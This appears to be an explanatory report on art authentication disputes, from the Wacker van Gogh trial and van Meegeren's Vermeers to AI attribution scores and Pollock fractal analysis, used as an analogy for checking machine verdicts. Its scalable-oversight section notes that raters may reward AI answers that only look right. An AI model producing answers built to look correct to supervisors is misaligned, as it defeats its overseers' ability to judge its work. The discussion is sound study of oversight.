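# Machine verdicts that experts cannot check: art authentication disputes and AI oversight

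## How paintings are attributed and what it takes to check a verdict

Attribution is the judgment of who made a work of art. Art historians reach it by studying the object, tracing its past owners and testing its materials, and they may revise it when new evidence appears. Owners, buyers and courts often want authentication, a simple yes or no on whether a painting is by the artist claimed. Laboratories, statisticians and, more recently, companies using neural networks also reach conclusions, some of which contradict those of art historians. In this report, a "machine verdict" is a conclusion produced by an instrument, a statistical procedure or an AI system.

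One clash of this kind became public in September 2025. Art Recognition, a Swiss company that assesses paintings from photographs, gave a score of 85.7% in favour of Caravaggio to a version of *The Lute Player* that once hung at Badminton House in England, according to The Irish Times' *AI analysis finds €81,000 painting dismissed as copy* (2025). Keith Christiansen, who had been head of European paintings at the Metropolitan Museum in New York, had called the picture a copy in 1990. He disputed the company's result as well, reports Kallir (2026), in *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?*

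Neither side could fully follow the other's reasoning. A specialist draws on years of looking at paintings that no outsider can repeat. Holland's *Masterpiece or cheap copy?* quotes the company's head, Carina Popovici, on how its networks reach their conclusions: "We can speculate, but we don't really, really know for sure." A verdict is checkable when someone other than its author can confirm or refute it with the means available to them, so the same verdict can be checkable for one person and not for another. A pigment analysis, for example, is checkable for a second laboratory but not for a dealer with a magnifying glass.

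### The three kinds of evidence

Long before neural networks, experts attributed paintings using connoisseurship, provenance and technical examination. *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication* (Popovici, Tarsis and colleagues, 2025), guidelines from Art Recognition and the nonprofit Center for Art Law, treats the three as interdependent.

In connoisseurship, a trained expert attributes a work by looking at it and comparing it with works whose authorship is as secure as possible. The Rubens scholar Nils Büttner concedes in CODART's *On AI and Connoisseurship* (2023), written for a network of museum curators, that a comparison is only as good as the works chosen for it. Experts can still judge quickly. Kallir, who compiled the catalogue raisonné of Egon Schiele (the scholarly list of works accepted as the artist's own), receives more than 100 submissions a year at her institute.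 She says about 95% are fakes or misattributions, and she and her staff recognise most of them without equipment. The 95% figure is the institute's own count of its rejections, so it doesn't measure how often its experts are right.

To claim that only Raphael could have painted a passage is to claim that nobody else could have imitated it. In *Connoisseurship*, the philosopher John Brown (2008) argues that a reliable judgment of this kind must rest on observing how well skilled painters can imitate such work when they try. They can imitate a good deal. Brown recalls the story of Giulio Romano, Raphael's assistant, who mistook Andrea del Sarto's copy of a Raphael portrait for the original and described how he had helped to paint it.

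Provenance is the documented history of who owned a work and where it has been. Researchers piece it together from inventories, account books, letters, sale catalogues and collectors' stamps. People forge these records too, and even a genuine one may fit more than one work. Defenders of two rival versions of *The Lute Player* have each matched their picture to the same description in a 1642 biography of Caravaggio.

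Technical examination uses physical or chemical tests to study a work's materials and hidden layers. Tree rings date a wooden panel, and carbon-14 dates organic material such as canvas. Raman spectroscopy identifies pigments from the way they scatter laser light, while X-rays and infrared imaging reveal earlier versions and drawing beneath the paint. Somebody still has to interpret these measurements.

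The three kinds of evidence have no fixed ranking, and laboratory evidence does not automatically come first. A document can overturn a judgment of style, and Brown notes that style can also discredit a document. An attribution is strongest when all three kinds of evidence agree, and most of the disputes worth studying began because they did not.

### Workshops and the missing single author

Some paintings cannot be attributed to one person. Büttner, in the CODART essay, describes how Rubens designed some pictures, executed others himself and had assistants copy his compositions. Rubens was open about this and charged clients twice as much for his own work as for the workshop's. Charney, an art historian who co-wrote the guidelines with Art Recognition, adds in *Patterns without desires* that Rubens delegated large parts of his compositions but painted the faces and hands himself.

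Suppose Rubens designed a picture, an assistant painted the drapery and the landscape, and Rubens finished the heads. Two scholars could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to label it "Rubens". The trade has graded terms for such cases. "Workshop of" means that assistants made the picture under the master's direction, "circle of" means that it is by an unidentified painter close to him, and "after" means that it is a copy. Sotheby's sold the Badminton Lute Player as "after Caravaggio" in 1969 and as "circle of Caravaggio" in 2001.

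Büttner estimates that a painting by Rubens's own hand now costs a thousand to ten thousand times as much as a workshop copy, so owners have a strong reason to ask for a yes or no on whether he painted a picture. If the picture was a collaboration, that question may have no correct answer against which to check an expert or a machine. Narrower questions, such as who painted the heads, do have answers, even if nobody can now recover them.

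### Materials can rule a painter out but not in

In Rubens's workshop, the master and his assistants used the same ready-primed panels and the same paint, so chemical analysis of the paint cannot tell their work apart. In general, technical evidence can rule out an attribution more easily than it can confirm one.

If the original paint on a painting attributed to a seventeenth-century artist contains a pigment that nobody made before the twentieth century, that artist did not paint it. This conclusion holds only if the sample came from the original paint, not a later restorer's retouching, and historians have dated the pigment correctly. If both are true, the exclusion is about as firm as anything in the field. Materials that fit the artist's period are much weaker evidence that the artist painted the work, because every pupil, rival and follower in the same city could buy them, and a careful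 forger can find an old canvas.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Say that a painting has three possible makers: the master, a pupil in his workshop and a modern forger. Before the test each is equally likely, at one in three. The laboratory then finds only materials of the right period. The master and the pupil would both have left that result for certain, while perhaps one forger in five would have taken the trouble. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the result if that person had painted the picture, and then rescales the products so that they add up to one:

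- master: 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.2), or about 45%
- pupil: 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.2), or about 45%
- forger: 0.2 ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.2), or about 9%

The probability that the master painted the picture has risen from 33% to 45%, only because forgery is now less likely. The master and the pupil are still equally likely. If the laboratory had instead found a pigment the master could not have used, the multiplier for the master would have been zero, making the master's probability zero however high it was before the test.

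Some researchers attribute the de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Madonna, to Raphael. Scientific American's *Mystery Portrait May Be a Raphael, Artificial Intelligence Suggests* recounts that many experts continued to dispute the attribution after pigment analysis, X-rays and historical research had suggested that Raphael might have painted it. Their doubts were reasonable, because compatible materials can show only that an artist might have made a painting.

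Stylistic evidence is weaker still. According to Brown, it can usually show only that an attribution is improbable, whereas physical evidence can show that it is impossible. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled photographs to sort new ones, relies on the appearance of the image, so its evidence is stylistic. Its score is also easy to misread. In Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can’t tell you*, the art historian Kiersten Thamm explains that a score of 85.7% measures how strongly the program associates an image with the category "Caravaggio", which is not necessarily the probability that Caravaggio painted the canvas.

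### Four ways to check a verdict

People who cannot follow the reasoning behind a verdict can still test it from outside, and there are four main ways of doing so.

One way to check a verdict is to repeat the procedure that produced it. The art historian Sharon Hecker told Holland that she would want to rerun such a study on the exact same dataset and get the same result, which outsiders cannot do without the companies' models and data. Art Recognition partly met this need in the dispute over the de Brécy Tondo, when it published the Raphael dataset behind its own analysis. Popovici and colleagues also recommend independent replication studies. Art Recognition's *Caravaggio’s Lute Player* already calls the company's analysis of that picture a "reproducible, empirical tie breaker", but anyone without access to the model has to take its reproducibility on trust. Repeating a study exposes slips,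 bad samples and invented results, but a flaw in the method will recur.

An independent method is a better check because it does not necessarily share the same flaw. Art Recognition gave a 97% score to a disputed van Gogh at the National Museum in Oslo, and researchers who studied the painting's materials and the artist's letters also concluded that it was genuine. Such agreement is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. A classifier is trained on paintings that connoisseurs have already accepted, so its agreement with connoisseurs may only reflect their own opinion. The artist's letters are not connected to the training set in this way.

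Independent methods can also disagree. In 2023, researchers at the University of Bradford used a computer to compare the faces in the de Brécy Tondo and Raphael's Sistine Madonna, and concluded that the paintings were "undoubtedly" by the same artist. Art Recognition reported an 85% chance that the Tondo was not by Raphael. At least one of these conclusions is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

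A known-answer test tries a method on cases whose correct answer is already established. Popovici ran her company's models on numerous paintings by Wolfgang Beltracchi, a German forger who went to prison for fraud, and told Holland that the models classified every one as fake. The correct answers here are unusually reliable because they come from a criminal case and do not depend on an expert's visual judgment. But a program that labeled every painting a fake would also get a perfect score, so a fair test must include genuine works too.

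The test archive in *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine* (Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) held 311 paintings attributed to Rembrandt and 1,014 by other artists, according to *Il quadro trovato in una soffitta nel Maine è davvero di Rembrandt?* (Pace, 2026). For most old paintings, the established attribution is itself an expert judgment. The test therefore measures agreement with experts, and if the machine corrected one of their mistakes, the correction would count as an error.

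The last of the four checks is to wait for a later fact, which is the most conclusive check when it works. The Dutch forger Han van Meegeren confessed to painting pictures that experts had accepted as Vermeers, to defend himself against the charge of selling national patrimony to the Nazis. Further looking had not revealed this. Brown calls such revelations unearned, and points out that nobody can tell in advance which cases will get one. Meanwhile, time destroys whatever hidden evidence there was.

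### How disputes end

A confession that the physical evidence confirms, or a document that fits only one object, can end an attribution dispute by establishing the truth.

Institutions often cannot wait for that, because a judge has to rule and an auction house has to describe the work in its catalogue. In *Greenberg Gallery v. Bauman*, a 1993 case over a mobile sold as the work of Alexander Calder, the court credited an expert whom the art market did not regard as the leading Calder authority, according to Chambers' *Art and Cultural Property Law 2026* (2026). The judgment decided the claim between buyers and seller but did not oblige collectors to change their minds about who made the mobile. A sale can also end the seller's need for an answer without settling the attribution. A *Judith Beheading Holofernes* found in a Toulouse attic was sold to an anonymous buyer in 2019, a few days before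 its planned auction, while its attribution to Caravaggio was still under strong challenge, according to an article from Oxford University Press.

In other disputes, the parties keep their positions. The National Gallery of Art in Washington concluded in 2022 that its *Girl with a Flute* was not by Vermeer, and the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam maintained that it was. After the Lute Player score, Sotheby's told Hyperallergic that it saw "no reason to question" its research and cataloguing from 2001 (*AI Company Says It Has Outsmarted Caravaggio Experts*).

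Settlement means the end of a dispute, whether or not anyone has established the truth. A forger's confession and a court's ruling both count. Settlement alone is therefore poor evidence of who made a painting, and it is necessary to check what ended each dispute.

### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisors cannot judge the output unaided. These methods are needed partly because of how developers train the systems. People, or programs standing in for them, rate the system's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When the answer is a very long computer program, or a proof in a field that only a handful of people understand, a rater may reward it for looking right. Researchers have proposed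 splitting such tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check, or having a second AI system search the answer for faults. They call these methods scalable because they hope supervision can keep up as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

Art authentication disputes and AI oversight both raise the question of what would justify competent people in accepting or rejecting a machine verdict they cannot confirm themselves. One important difference is the supply of known answers for testing. Only a few dozen paintings by Caravaggio survive, so anyone testing a method on his work soon runs out of them. The supervisors of an AI system can often write new test questions with known answers, although these may be easier than the questions on which they most need help.

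## Case histories of laboratory tests against connoisseurs

In 1932, a criminal court in Berlin considered laboratory tests of paintings. Charney, in Phaidon's *Foiling the forgers with Noah Charney*, calls the case the first trial to use forensic tests to decide whether works of art were authentic. The judges had to weigh the tests against the opinions of van Gogh specialists, who contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. Judges, collectors and museum directors later faced similar choices over a group of supposed Vermeers and two statues that American museums had bought as ancient Greek works.

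### The Wacker trial

Otto Wacker was a dancer who became an art dealer. From about 1925 he sold Berlin galleries paintings as the work of van Gogh. He said they came from a Russian aristocrat who had smuggled them to Switzerland, and that naming the man would endanger his relatives in the Soviet Union. In 1928 the Dutch scholar J.-B. de la Faille published the first catalogue raisonné of van Gogh, which included 33 of Wacker's pictures. De la Faille and two German critics, Julius Meier-Graefe and Hans Rosenhagen, also wrote certificates of authenticity. Experts earned 25 to 80 marks for such opinions, according to Kunst und Auktionen's *Tanz der Eitelkeiten* (2020), while buyers paid Wacker 25,000 to 65,000 marks for a picture.

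A connoisseur exposed the fraud. In January 1928 the Paul Cassirer gallery in Berlin was about to open a van Gogh exhibition when four of Wacker's pictures arrived late. Grete Ring, who ran the gallery with a partner, saw them on the floor among the other exhibits and immediately took them for fakes. Her partner agreed that all four were fake, according to his son, Feilchenfeldt, in *Van Gogh fakes*. Until then Wacker had shown dealers one picture at a time, each already certified by an expert, so few people had compared several of his pictures with a roomful of genuine van Goghs.

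The trial opened on 6 April 1932. Specialists had examined sixteen of the pictures closely. Feilchenfeldt's account, which draws on newspaper reports, gives their conclusions.

| Witness | Grounds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| De la Faille | Style and van Gogh's letters | Five of the 33 are genuine |
| H. P. Bremmer, Dutch art adviser | "Inner perception" of line and colour | Eight genuine, eight forged |
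| Rosenhagen | Style | Inferior but genuine |
| Meier-Graefe | Style, and new doubts about Wacker | All forged |
| Ludwig Justi, director of Berlin's Nationalgalerie | Comparison with genuine works | All forged |
| Martin de Wild, Dutch paint analyst | Tests of the paint | Contains resin that van Gogh's paint lacked |
| Helmut Ruhemann, Berlin conservator | Colour and cleaning tests | Eleven of sixteen forged |
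| Kurt Wehlte, restorer | X-rays | Technique differs from a genuine picture |

De la Faille accepted all 33 pictures in 1928, rejected them all in a book on false van Goghs in 1930 and readmitted five at the trial. Bremmer judged sixteen of the pictures and called eight genuine, including those five. The Van Gogh Museum Journal's catalogue *The Wacker forgeries* (2002) lists all sixteen as forgeries, so both men were wrong about the five they both accepted. By the same standard Justi was right about all sixteen, but since none was genuine, his record is no evidence that he would have recognised a real van Gogh.

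Two experts can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the picture. Tromp (2006), in *De strijd om de echte Vincent van Gogh*, attributes some of the contradictory verdicts on van Gogh's work to different methods and incomplete facts, and others to money, personal honour and struggles for authority. De la Faille readmitted five pictures and had a financial interest in one of them, *Road with Two Poplars*, which a later scholar investigated. Bremmer advised the collector Helene Kröller-Müller, who owned a Wacker seascape.

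The judges were hardly better able to assess the laboratory work, since people without specialist knowledge could not check the technical findings any more than the experts' opinions (Kienlechner, 2023, *Wenn es um van Gogh Fälschungen geht*). But another chemist with a paint sample could have looked for de Wild's resin. Ruhemann's evidence was easier to explain to a court, because he reported that somebody had deliberately added dirt and dents, presumably to make the pictures look old.

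Wehlte may have used his X-rays to compare one forgery with another, a problem that nobody in court seems to have noticed. An X-ray image shows where dense materials such as lead white lie thickly, and so gives some idea of how a painter built up a picture. Genuine van Goghs usually remain recognisable in X-rays. Studio International (1967) printed a pair of images in which the subject is clear in a genuine picture but has almost vanished in a Wacker copy. Wehlte compared a forged reaper in a wheatfield with a similar picture that Justi had bought in Paris in 1929. Scholars now doubt that the second picture is genuine, according to the museum's record, Nationalgalerie's *Schnitter im Kornfeld (in der Manier von Vincent van Gogh)*. If it was also a fake, Feilchenfeldt observes, the X-rays proved only that two different forgers had been at work.

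Wehlte was also still learning to read X-ray images. Kammer (2022), in *„… ein Maler, der sich Wissenschaft und Technik zunutze macht …“*, studied his notes from June 1931, when he X-rayed 90 works in six days at the Städel museum in Frankfurt. On one early Italian panel, he took a dense ground layer for lead white, although it was probably coarse gypsum. He also could not explain a dark pattern on the saint's robe, which the painter had made by scratching through paint to the metal leaf beneath. He recorded his doubts and later made test panels to improve his readings. In 1932, though, few people in Germany could have corrected him.

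The most useful evidence at the trial needed no special training to understand. Van Gogh's nephew, Vincent Willem van Gogh, testified that the family's sales records showed no large sale to a Russian. Only Paul Cassirer had bought pictures in such numbers. Feilchenfeldt considers this the most important testimony of the trial, because it left 33 paintings with no explanation of where they had been for 35 years. Police had also searched the studio of Wacker's brother Leonhard, a painter and restorer, and found a forged reaper picture and a colour study for it, signed "LW 27".

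Scholars later strengthened the case by tracing almost every Wacker picture to an original that the brothers could have seen or known from a reproduction. For example, soon after a gallery gave Wacker a genuine *Olive Trees* to sell, he offered three more versions. In a still life copied from another van Gogh, the forger turned the potatoes into bread rolls.

On 19 April 1932 the court found Wacker guilty of fraud and, in some instances, of falsifying documents. After an appeal his sentence was 19 months in prison and a fine of 30,000 marks. Experts and owners continued to disagree about individual pictures. De la Faille listed seven of them as genuine in 1939. The 1970 edition of his catalogue, which other scholars revised after his death, still accepted one and included another with reservations. The American collector Chester Dale and Kröller-Müller continued to believe their pictures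 were genuine, and their museums reclassified the pictures only after the two collectors had died.

Kienlechner argues that nobody at the trial could say with certainty whether the pictures were false. That may be a fair description of the witnesses in 1932, but the family records, the find in the studio and the identified models now make forgery by far the best explanation. The laboratory tests supported that conclusion but were not decisive.

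### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

Wacker's pictures had failed several technical tests. Han van Meegeren, the Dutch forger whose confession is in the previous section, took much more trouble to pass such tests. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, one of the most respected historians of Dutch art, endorsed *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer. The Rembrandt Society, a Dutch association that helps museums buy art, paid $170,000 for it, according to *The Van Meegeren Art Forgeries*, a university teaching sheet on the mathematics of the case.

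Van Meegeren knew how laboratories examined old paintings. He bought cheap old pictures and scraped off the paint, so that his canvases would be the right age. For Christ's robe in the Emmaus picture he used natural ultramarine, a blue pigment Vermeer had also used, made from the stone lapis lazuli. The hardness of old paint was more difficult to fake, because oil paint takes many decades to harden fully, and solvents that barely affect a seventeenth-century picture will soften a recent one. Van Meegeren therefore mixed phenol and formaldehyde into his paint and baked the finished painting in an oven, where the mixture set into a hard resin similar to the plastic Bakelite.

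Such preparation removes most of the value of a passed test. In the previous section's invented example of a master, a pupil and a forger, finding materials of the right period made the master more likely to be the painter only because four forgers in five would not have used them. If every forger prepared as carefully as van Meegeren, forgers would pass as often as the master, and the buyer would learn nothing from the result.

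Dutch investigators arrested van Meegeren in May 1945 because a supposed Vermeer, *Christ and the Adulteress*, had reached the Nazi leader Hermann Göring through him. In July he announced that he had painted it himself, along with the Emmaus picture and several others. Many people thought he was lying to escape a charge of collaboration. According to Essential Vermeer, a website on the painter, he began another "Vermeer", *Jesus Among the Doctors*, under police guard, using the same materials and techniques. When he learned that prosecutors had changed the charge to forgery, he refused to finish and age the picture. The demonstration showed that he could paint something of the kind, but not that he had painted the Emmaus picture, which many people thought far better.

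The court appointed an international committee under the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans. He did the technical work with Wiebo Froentjes, a chemist at the Dutch justice ministry, and de Wild, the paint analyst from the Wacker trial. According to *Counting Vermeer*, published by the Netherlands Institute for Art History (RKD), they saw many more cracks on the surfaces of van Meegeren's pictures than in the X-rays. In a genuine old painting, the two sets of cracks correspond. The X-rays also showed little contrast between light and shadow in the faces, whereas an X-ray of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* shows a great deal.

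The committee's chemical tests also detected phenol-formaldehyde, which nobody made before the nineteenth century, in several of the paintings. They found cobalt blue, a pigment that did not exist in Vermeer's lifetime, in the picture sold to Göring. The Art Newspaper's *Van Meegeren's secret supplies* (2010) reports that Van Meegeren had bought his natural ultramarine from the London firm Winsor & Newton and could no longer get it during the war.

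These findings were easier to check than Wehlte's X-rays had been. Coremans sent the X-ray images for comment to George Stout and Rutherford Gettens, specialists associated with Harvard's Fogg Art Museum. Other chemists could test the paint for the resin and compare its contents with the recipe van Meegeren gave in his confession. If he had invented the story to save himself, it would be hard to explain how a modern resin had got into paintings supposedly by Vermeer.

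The trial opened on 29 October 1947. The court convicted van Meegeren of forgery in November and sentenced him to a year in prison, and he died on 30 December. Some people still could not accept that the painter of the feeble later pictures had also painted the Emmaus picture. Coremans's committee answered that van Meegeren had put his full effort into his first great success to prove his talent, and had grown careless once he saw how easily his work sold. This explanation is plausible, but it was a guess about his state of mind, and it did not persuade the doubters.

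The Belgian expert Jean Decoen was the most persistent of them. In a 1951 book, he argued that the Emmaus picture and a *Last Supper* belonging to the Rotterdam collector Daniël George van Beuningen were both genuine Vermeers. Van Beuningen sued Coremans for the damage his findings had done to the painting's value. Coremans responded with evidence that a judge could assess by eye. X-rays of the *Last Supper* showed an older hunting scene beneath it, and Coremans produced a photograph of that scene taken before van Meegeren painted over it. He also produced a witness who confirmed that van Meegeren had bought the hunting scene in 1940. The Belgian courts sided with Coremans in the case, which van Beuningen's heirs continued after his death.

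### Dating the lead in the Emmaus picture

The hunting scene settled the matter for the *Last Supper*, but it was not evidence about the Emmaus picture. In the late 1960s, the chemist Bernard Keisch and his colleagues in Pittsburgh developed a way of dating lead white, which provided direct evidence about the age of that picture's paint. Painters had used this pigment for centuries, and van Meegeren had no reason to avoid it.

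The method relies on smelting, which upsets the balance between two radioactive elements in lead ore. The ore contains a little uranium, which decays through several other elements, including radium-226 and then lead-210, into stable lead. In undisturbed ore, lead-210 forms as fast as it decays, so it has the same activity as radium-226, meaning that the same number of atoms decay each minute. Smelting removes most of the radium with the waste but leaves the lead-210, which is chemically the same as ordinary lead. With little radium left to replenish it, the excess lead-210 halves every 22 years. Lead-210 is therefore much more active than radium-226 in fresh lead white, and about equally active in lead white that is several centuries old.

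Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) tested lead-210 dating on samples of known age. They measured polonium-210, a product of lead-210 whose radiation is easier to count, and compared its activity with that of radium. In all 35 samples of twentieth-century artists' lead white, the polonium was more active than the radium, usually many times over. In ten samples from the eighteenth century or earlier, the two were essentially equal. Nineteenth-century samples gave less clear results. In a French portrait from the 1830s, for example, the difference was smaller than the measurement error. Attribution methods are rarely tested against known answers like this. The answers here were dates, which did not depend on anyone's opinion about who had painted what.

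To test a supposed Vermeer, assume that it really is 300 years old and calculate how active its lead-210 must have been when the lead was new. Let A be the activity of the lead-210 today, r the activity of the radium, and t the age in years. The excess, A − r, has halved every 22 years, so it must be doubled once for every 22 years of the assumed age. Adding the radium back gives:

initial activity = A × 2^(t/22) − r × (2^(t/22) − 1)

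For the Emmaus picture, A is 8.5 and r is 0.8 disintegrations per minute per gram. An age of 300 years is about 13.6 half-lives, and 2 to the power of 13.6 (unrounded, 300/22) is about 12,734:

8.5 × 12,734 − 0.8 × 12,733 ≈ 98,050

No plausible lead white could have had an initial activity of 98,050. The highest initial activities that Keisch and colleagues found were between 100 and 200, which they calculated corresponds to ore with 0.01% to 0.02% uranium. By the same proportion, 98,050 would require ore with about 10% uranium, but the most uranium-rich lead ores they knew of contained a few percent.

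The same formula gives a plausible result for a modern picture. If the lead was about 30 years old when Keisch measured it, its initial activity was about 21, close to 16, the most common value among the 1967 samples. But the measurement cannot fix the date at 1937. An initial activity of 200 would put the smelting about a century before the test, so the lead could in principle date from the 1860s. The result rules out Vermeer, but the case against van Meegeren still depends on the confession and the other evidence.

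*The Van Meegeren Art Forgeries* gives measurements for five more paintings. The last column below gives the formula's result for each, assuming an age of 300 years.

| Painting | Polonium-210 | Radium-226 | Implied initial activity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disciples at Emmaus | 8.5 | 0.8 | 98,000 |
| Washing of Feet | 12.6 | 0.26 | 157,000 |
| Woman Reading Music | 10.3 | 0.3 | 127,000 |
| Woman Playing Mandolin | 8.2 | 0.17 | 102,000 |
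| Lace Maker | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1,300 |
| Laughing Girl | 5.5 | 6.0 | −6,400 |

The negative figure for *Laughing Girl* is physically impossible and arises because the formula multiplies measurement errors by nearly 13,000. For *Lace Maker*, raising the radium reading from 1.4 to 1.5 would lower the implied initial activity from about 1,300 to 1.5. The important result for both paintings is that the polonium and radium readings are nearly equal, as they are in old lead.

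Old lead in a picture does not prove that Vermeer painted it. The National Gallery of Art in Washington owns two pictures, *The Lacemaker* and *The Smiling Girl*, with titles similar to those of two pictures in the teaching sheet's table. Specialists now think that both of the gallery's pictures are forgeries from about 1925, according to The Art Newspaper (2022). The teaching sheet does not give enough detail to establish that its pictures are the same ones. If they are, two forgeries passed the lead test.

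Keisch and colleagues warned that some natural mineral pigments are radioactive enough to make modern paint look old. Gypsum, a common ingredient of grounds, can make old paint look modern, because adding 10% of it to lead white cut the radium reading to about a quarter of its true value. The remedy was to take samples of fairly pure lead white.

A forger today could also pass the test by starting with old lead. The samples in the 1967 study included a sixteenth-century English pipe and a piece of Roman lead, both of which had lost their excess lead-210 long before. Lead white made from such a pipe would pass even if it were new. Keisch and colleagues knew that forgers learn about new tests and find ways round them. Their test was strong evidence against the Emmaus picture partly because van Meegeren painted it thirty years before the test existed, so he could not have prepared for it.

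The result for the Emmaus picture, at least, was unusually open to checking. A second laboratory could repeat the measurement if the museum allowed another sample. Anyone who accepted the two readings and the half-life could work out the result with a calculator, without trusting Coremans's or Decoen's judgment of the painting.

### The Getty kouros

In the van Meegeren case, better laboratory work confirmed the earlier findings, but at the J. Paul Getty Museum in California it undermined the results of earlier tests. In 1985 the museum bought a marble kouros, a standing nude youth of a type that Greek sculptors carved in the sixth century BC. Several prominent scholars, including the Italian art historian Federico Zeri and the American archaeologist Evelyn Harrison, doubted its authenticity. One common objection was that the hair, body and feet seemed to belong to different regions and decades.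 Defenders replied that few such statues survive and that a sculptor might have combined styles.

The museum had asked the geologist Stanley Margolis to examine the stone, who found that it was dolomite, a marble containing both calcium and magnesium. Most of the magnesium had gone from the surface, leaving a thin crust of calcite. He argued that this change takes centuries and that a forger could not reproduce it. The museum gave more weight to this finding than to the doubts about style, which rested on the impressions of people who disagreed among themselves.

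The crust was evidence of antiquity only if there was no quick way to make one. Nobody knew of a quick way in the 1980s, but that did not show that none existed. In the early 1990s the geochemist Miriam Kastner produced a similar change in dolomite in her laboratory. A forger would still have found the process difficult, and nobody has shown that one used it on the kouros. But the crust was no longer proof of great age, and the question of style was open again.

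Meanwhile, other evidence had raised doubts about the statue. One of the letters documenting its past, dated 1952, carried a postcode that the German post office did not introduce until the 1970s. A false letter does not prove that the statue is modern, since people also forge papers for genuine antiquities that were dug up illegally. In 1990 the museum learned of a fake marble torso that resembled the kouros and acquired the torso for comparison.

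Art historians, archaeologists and scientists discussed the kouros at a meeting in Athens in 1992 but did not agree. The museum's label then described the statue as "Greek, about 530 B.C., or modern forgery". The museum later took it off display. Outside specialists could check the geological argument, and one had found the gap in it, but this left the museum less certain than when it bought the statue.

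### The Metropolitan Museum's bronze horse

Technical evidence at first favoured the kouros, a doubtful object. The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York had the opposite experience with a small bronze horse, which it bought in 1923 and long exhibited as ancient Greek. In December 1967 Joseph Noble, an administrator at the museum who had studied ancient techniques, announced that the horse was a modern forgery.

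Noble had noticed a fine line along the middle of the horse. He took it for the seam left by a mould in several pieces, and concluded that the maker had used a method of sand casting unknown to the ancient Greeks. Gamma-ray images showed a sandy core and an iron wire inside, which he thought supported this conclusion. People could see the line for themselves, and the museum withdrew the horse from display. But it took specialists in ancient bronze casting to judge whether Noble had interpreted the line correctly, and some of them disagreed with him.

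The horse's core offered an independent check. When a founder casts a hollow bronze, the molten metal flows around a core of clay and sand and heats it strongly. Thermoluminescence dating can later determine when this happened from mineral grains in the core. As Time's *Fakes & Frauds* explains, minerals absorb radiation from traces of uranium, thorium and potassium, and heating releases the stored energy. A laboratory reheats a sample, measures the light it gives off and works out the total radiation dose since the last heating. Dividing that by the annual dose gives the age. With invented figures, a grain that had absorbed 10 units at 0.005 units a year would have last been hot 2,000 years ago.

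Noble's own investigation had complicated this test, because the gamma rays had added to the radiation dose in the core. The scientists got round the problem by using grains of zircon, which contain so much uranium and thorium that the extra dose made little difference. Their result showed that the core had last been hot in antiquity. A forger could not have got the same result by packing a modern bronze with ancient clay, because the molten metal would have heated the clay and erased its stored dose.

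A new examination of the bronze also ruled out the supposed seam. Investigators concluded that the maker had used the ancient lost-wax method, in which molten metal replaces a wax model, and they linked the line to moulds later taken from the horse to make copies. In December 1972 the museum announced that the horse was ancient. Noble had misread the metal, and the dating agreed with the specialists who had accepted the horse on its style, so the museum did not have to choose between the laboratory and the connoisseurs.

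### Why famous disputes are a poor measure of accuracy

In these cases, outsiders could check a verdict when it rested on evidence they could examine or a test they could repeat. Judges could read the van Gogh family's sales records and compare the hunting scene with an X-ray, and scientists could repeat a radioactivity measurement or try to grow a calcite crust. Outsiders had no comparable way to check a specialist's confidence in a judgment of style or a reading of an X-ray image.

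These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often laboratories are right. A routine test that agrees with the art historians does not end up in court or in the newspapers. The famous cases are disputes, in which laboratories and art historians each make errors more often than in ordinary work.

Suppose a laboratory gives the wrong yes-or-no answer for 1% of works, experts do so for 10%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 works, only the experts will be wrong on about 99 and only the laboratory on about 9, which makes about 108 disputes. The laboratory is wrong in about 8% of these disputes, although its error rate over all 1,000 works is only 1%. The experts are wrong in the other 92%, which exaggerates their error rate even more. Both are wrong on about one other work, but because they agree, that error doesn't appear among the disputes.

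The actual selection is even stronger because journalists and historians prefer valuable objects, embarrassed museums and dramatic reversals. They also rely on disputes that somebody eventually resolved, so they miss forgeries that fooled both the experts and the laboratory. Such forgeries are probably still hanging in museums under the wrong names.

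## The fractal test of disputed Pollock paintings

In 2005 a physicist was asked to judge some paintings supposedly by Jackson Pollock, using photographs and a statistic calculated from the pattern of the paint. Pollock, an American abstract painter who died in 1956, poured and dripped paint onto canvas laid on the floor.

The filmmaker Alex Matter found 32 small drip paintings in a Long Island storage locker in 2002 or 2003 (accounts differ). The locker had belonged to his late parents, the photographer Herbert Matter and the painter Mercedes Matter, who were friends of Pollock. The Harvard Crimson reported that the paintings were wrapped in brown paper labeled "32 Jackson experimental works". Matter dated them to between 1946 and 1949 from their drip style and notes on the wrapping, according to The New York Sun's *Peering Into Pollock*.

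Pollock specialists disagreed about the find. Ellen Landau, an art historian at Case Western Reserve University, called the pictures "pure Jackson". She had no financial stake in them, according to the Sun Journal (2006), and had once served on the authentication board of the Pollock-Krasner Foundation, which represents the artist's estate. Francis O'Connor and Eugene Thaw, who compiled Pollock's catalogue raisonné and had also authenticated works for the Foundation, did not accept the pictures as genuine.

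The Foundation had stopped considering new works after 1996, but it made an exception for this find and asked Richard Taylor, a physicist at the University of Oregon, to analyse some of the paintings. Taylor describes the request in the University of Oregon's *The Curse of Jackson Pollock*. O'Connor had told him that he could recognise a real Pollock in seconds but struggled to explain how, especially in court. Taylor hoped that a computer could support O'Connor's judgement with numbers. He delivered his results in July 2005, and the Foundation released them the following February. None of the six paintings he analysed matched the pattern he had found in Pollock's work.

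### How box counting works

Taylor's method looks for fractals, which are patterns whose small parts resemble the whole. A coastline is a common example, because a single cove can be as ragged as a whole bay. Box counting measures how the amount of visible detail grows as one looks more closely:

1. Separate a digital photograph of the painting into one image for each colour of paint.
2. Lay a grid of square boxes over an image and count the boxes that contain any of that paint.
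3. Repeat the count with smaller and smaller boxes.
4. Plot the logarithm of the count, N, against the logarithm of the box size, L.

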